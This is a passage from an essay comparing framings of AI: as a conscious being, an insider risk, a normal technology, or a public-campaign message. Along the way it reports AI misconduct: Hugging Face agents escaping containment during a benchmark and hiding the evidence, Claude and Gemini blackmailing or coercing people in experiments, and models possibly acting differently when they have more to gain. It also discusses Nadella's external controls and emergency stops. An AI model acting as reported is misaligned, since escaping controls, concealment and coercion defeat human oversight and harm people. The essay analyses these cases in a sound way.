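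The separate warning about control concerns effects, so it could be right even if Claude were conscious. Suleyman asks readers to imagine the Hugging Face agents believing that people were imprisoning them unfairly, but by his own account the agents broke out without that belief. Anthropic's results point mildly the other way, since training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, made Claude blackmail people less often. Those documents covered much more than welfare, so the results can't isolate the effect of the passages on moral status.

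Anthropic or Microsoft could find out by training two copies of a model on the same constitution, with those passages removed for one copy, and testing how each responds to shutdown and correction. For now, Microsoft has decided the question by policy. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) reports that Suleyman would oppose comparable protections there as long as he holds his job.

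### An insider with limited access

Satya Nadella, Suleyman's chief executive, combines the colleague and threat framings. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports his advice that companies treat advanced models as insider risks, the term security staff use for employees and contractors who could do damage from within. Anyone capable who has access to important systems can make a mistake, and an attacker can turn them against the company, though Nadella does not think the models are malicious.

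Companies already know how to manage such people by checking identities, limiting what each person can access and logging what everyone does. Nadella wants the same for AI, plus a way for an authorised person to stop a model in the middle of a task. He would not let a model check its own work, and he wants the controls kept outside the model to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". This is good advice, although it also suits Microsoft, which sells software for running and supervising other companies' models.

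The insider comparison is more accurate than the Terminator or the friendly teammate, because it implies useful work, access and possible harm without implying hatred or good faith. But unlike an AI, a human insider fears dismissal and prison, works at human speed and cannot run as 1,200 copies. Controls that stop one dishonest accountant may therefore not stop a group of agents that share what they learn.

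### An ordinary product that people can govern

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a new species, whether hostile or friendly. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They expect AI to change society a great deal, but over decades, because organisations need time to adopt new methods and are slow to trust them where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that a system like the paperclip machine would have to prove itself in less important jobs before anyone gave it so much power, and that it would fail in those jobs because it took its instructions so literally.

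They therefore favour resilience, meaning defences that limit damage whatever its cause, over attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted companies.

Slow adoption protects against some dangers, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. Those agents did their damage while working on a benchmark, so it did not depend on hospitals or banks adopting them. A system could also do well in minor jobs and then behave differently when it has more to gain. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that stolen credentials and software flaws are ordinary security problems with ordinary remedies. The best argument for their policy is that better defences would be worth having even if their forecast that AI will be a normal technology is wrong.

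The FrameWorks Institute recommends a similar description because of its effect on the public. In *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, its chief executive, Nat Kendall-Taylor (2026), thinks predictions of utopia and of apocalypse both make the future sound inevitable and give people nothing to do about it. The institute advises campaigners to explain first that people make AI products, then that the makers and their data have biases, and finally that the public and its representatives can hold companies in check.

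Kendall-Taylor also dislikes language that attributes emotions and motives to AI. If people picture rogue agents, he argues, they look for ways to punish the agents or keep them out, and overlook the company that built them. That is a sound point about who should answer for a breach, but engineers still need to describe what the agents did, including that they hid the evidence, or they won't know what to guard against next time.

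The worry about fatalism is plausible, and it fits the experiment in which hopeful appeals raised support for regulation most. However, FrameWorks' own published results measured what people understood about AI, not whether they wanted laws. The advice also includes Kendall-Taylor's claim that AI products are "things over which humans have control". People do control the decision to build and sell them, but whether they control the most capable agents after release is disputed. A campaigner who promises control that developers don't have would be falsely reassuring people. "People can still decide how to build this" makes the same appeal and is easier to defend.

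### May a frame mislead for a good cause?

Every frame leaves something out, so omission alone doesn't make a frame dishonest. A frame misleads when its effect depends on people believing something false. A warning that agents have escaped their containers and hidden the evidence is persuasive because those things happened. Putting a picture of a Terminator beside it adds the idea that the agents hate us, whether the person who put it there knows this or hasn't thought about it.

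Someone who believes that extinction is a real possibility might accept the deception, because it would be hard to object to a false picture that helped to pass a law that saved everyone. But that argument holds only if the picture changes opinion and the deception stays hidden. In experiments, such pictures have barely changed opinion. Suppose a misleading campaign wins over three people in every 100 but loses ten in every 100 if journalists expose it. On average, it loses more people than it wins over once the chance of exposure passes 30 percent. Campaigners who want the public to believe a second warning have even more to lose.

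A false picture of AI can also lead to the wrong law. Voters who fear robots may be satisfied with a ban on armed robots and ignore software running in a data centre. An employer who calls a program a colleague to reassure nervous staff takes a similar risk, because some of them may then check its work less carefully.

One test of a frame is whether it would still work if the audience knew why the speaker chose it. Nadella's comparison passes, since he openly says he doesn't consider the models malicious. A company that calls AI a colleague to reduce objections from its staff would probably fail, because telling them the reason would make them object more.

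The same test applies to what people tell an AI. In Hryszko's blackmail experiment, the paragraph that made Gemini less coercive included a false assurance that nobody was testing it. Future models may learn about that experiment from their training data, and such assurances may then stop working even when they are true.
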